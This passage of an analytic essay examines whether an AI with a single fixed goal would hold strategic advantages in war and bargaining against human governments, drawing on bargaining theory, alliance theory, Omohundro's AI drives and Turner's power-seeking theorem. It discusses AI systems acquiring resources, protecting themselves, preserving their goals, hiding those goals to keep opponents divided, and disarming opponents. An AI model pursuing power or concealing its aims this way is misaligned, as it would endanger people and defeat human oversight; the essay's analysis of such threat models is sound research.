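Hitler hoped that President Roosevelt's death in April 1945 would split the Allies in the same way, but it did not. Allies can defeat an enemy they all fear without agreeing on what a good peace would be. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had very different political purposes and were already quarrelling over Poland, but they still agreed on a military objective, the unconditional surrender of Germany, and left many of their disputes until afterwards.

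Statistical work also suggests that having more allies can outweigh the trouble of managing them. Benjamin Graham, Erik Gartzke and Christopher Fariss argued in 2017 that democracies win largely because they fight in bigger coalitions. Ajin Choi argued in 2004 that democracies make better partners. Both studies attribute the advantage to cooperation between governments that keep their own aims.

The third premise is therefore true only of some disputes. A dispute helps the enemy if it makes an ally leave or delays a decision until it is too late, but hurts the enemy if it reveals that a plan is bad.

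### What a stubborn bargainer gains

Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a bargainer who cannot back down may get more than one who can, because the other side must either concede or go without a deal. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul showed in 2000 that even a small chance that a bargainer cannot back down can help that bargainer.

Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 1, and each demands 0.6. Either can settle now by accepting the 0.4 that the other leaves it. If each month of delay reduces the value of a settlement by 10%, a side that waits a month loses 0.04, but it gains an extra 0.2 if the other gives in. Waiting is worthwhile if the other side has at least about a 20% chance of giving in that month. In equilibrium, a side that is only pretending to be stubborn gives in at about that rate. The longer a side holds out, the more likely it seems that it will never give in.

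Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is truly stubborn, while A thinks the chance that B is truly stubborn is only 1%. At these rates, A would need about 11.5 months to convince B completely, and B would need 23 months to convince A. Because B would take longer, there is a 90% chance that it gives in immediately. A can expect about 0.58 and B 0.4. But if each starts with a 1% chance of being stubborn, both can expect only 0.4, and delay destroys the other 0.2.

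A player can also gain by pursuing a goal that differs from its true interests. Suppose two countries, A and B, share a fishing ground where each ship earns 12 minus the total number of ships. If both maximise their earnings, each sends four ships and earns 16. Now suppose A's leaders love ships and value each one at 3 more than it earns. A sends six, B's best reply is to cut its fleet to three, and A earns 18 while B earns 9. Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel proved in 2007 that in almost every game, some distortion of this kind benefits a player because of how it changes the opponent's behaviour. But if B's leaders value ships as A's do, each country sends five and earns only 10.

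In both examples, the gain depends on what the opponent believes. If people could inspect an AI's goal, it might convince them more easily than a government could that it will never back down. But at present nobody can reliably read a large model's goals.

A fixed goal is also different from a fixed demand. An AI that wanted as much territory as possible would accept a 0.4 share if it expected to end up with less by holding out. Refusing to compromise would help it only if it were bound to its demand or could pretend to be.

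### What rigidity costs

Governments can often save a deal by adding a concession on another issue. An AI with only one final goal would readily trade away everything else, but nobody could compensate it for giving up what it wanted. If its opponents could not give that up either, they might have no deal to offer, and the AI would have to fight for something it could otherwise have shared.

An AI with one fixed goal would also be easier to predict, because opponents who knew the goal would know what to threaten and what the AI would give up to protect it. Still, AlphaZero's opponents know its goal is to win, but they can't work out its next move from that, and they lose anyway. In bargaining, though, opponents can sometimes use the goal to work out the least the AI will accept.

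The greatest disadvantage may be that opponents unite against the AI. Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states tend to ally against whichever state threatens them most, judging the threat partly by that state's apparent intentions. An AI that announced a goal incompatible with everyone else's could end many of the disputes that the third premise relies on. It could hide the goal to keep its opponents divided, but then it would not win concessions by being known as stubborn.

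### Power as a goal for every purpose

A system might be able to start preparing for its final goal before identifying it. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to acquire resources, protect themselves and keep their goals from changing, unless their designers prevented it. Money and computing power are useful whether a system's goal is to cure diseases or win a war.

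Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed part of this idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose one road leads to a single town and another leads to a junction from which a system can reach any of three other towns. If the system's ranking of the four towns is chosen at random, its top choice will lie beyond the junction three times out of four, so it should take the second road that often. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most goals is similarly to keep more options open.

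When the final aim is vague or may change, trainers could reward a system in a simulator for holding resources and keeping options open, and someone could choose among those options later. But human governments can pursue the same things. Factions that disagree about what a war is for can still agree to build ammunition factories, so the AI's advantage would come from pursuing power more effectively than they do.

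The theorem is narrower than the argument people often build on it, because it concerns the best policy for each goal, whereas training produces imperfect systems whose goals are not a random sample of all possible ones. Turner has since warned against using it to predict how trained systems will behave. In preference tests by Mazeika and colleagues, models' preferences leaned moderately towards gaining power without coercion, but more capable models were more opposed to coercive power.

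Power is also harder to pursue when other players react. Germany gained territory and industry by taking Alsace and much of Lorraine in 1871, but the annexation also gave France a lasting reason to join Germany's enemies. A system rewarded for territory would have counted only the gain. Any score for power is a proxy, and someone must decide how much weight to give an ally's trust relative to tanks.

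Eventually the system also has to use its options. In the road example, a system rewarded only for keeping options open would stay at the junction and never enter a town.

### Knowing the goal and ending the war

A fixed goal could solve three of the four problems with win conditions for the AI itself. The goal would be precise, it would stay the same, and the AI's copies would not dispute it. But the AI still might not be able to observe whether it had succeeded. If it wanted to deter attacks on its data centres, for example, it could not be sure after a year without attacks that it had deterred anyone, and governments have the same problem.

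Its opponents would not have to accept its standard either. In the bargaining model, a settlement has to suit both sides, and an AI's certainty about what it wants does not make the other side agree. Whether a fixed goal helps to end the war depends on the goal. If the AI wanted only one island, its opponents could give up the island with some confidence that the AI would not demand more. If it wanted as much territory as possible, they would expect it to break any settlement once it was stronger, so the stability of its goal would give them a reason to keep fighting.

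An AI that could disarm its opponents would not need their consent. But disarming them would take superior force, and an AI with several competing goals could use the same force just as well.
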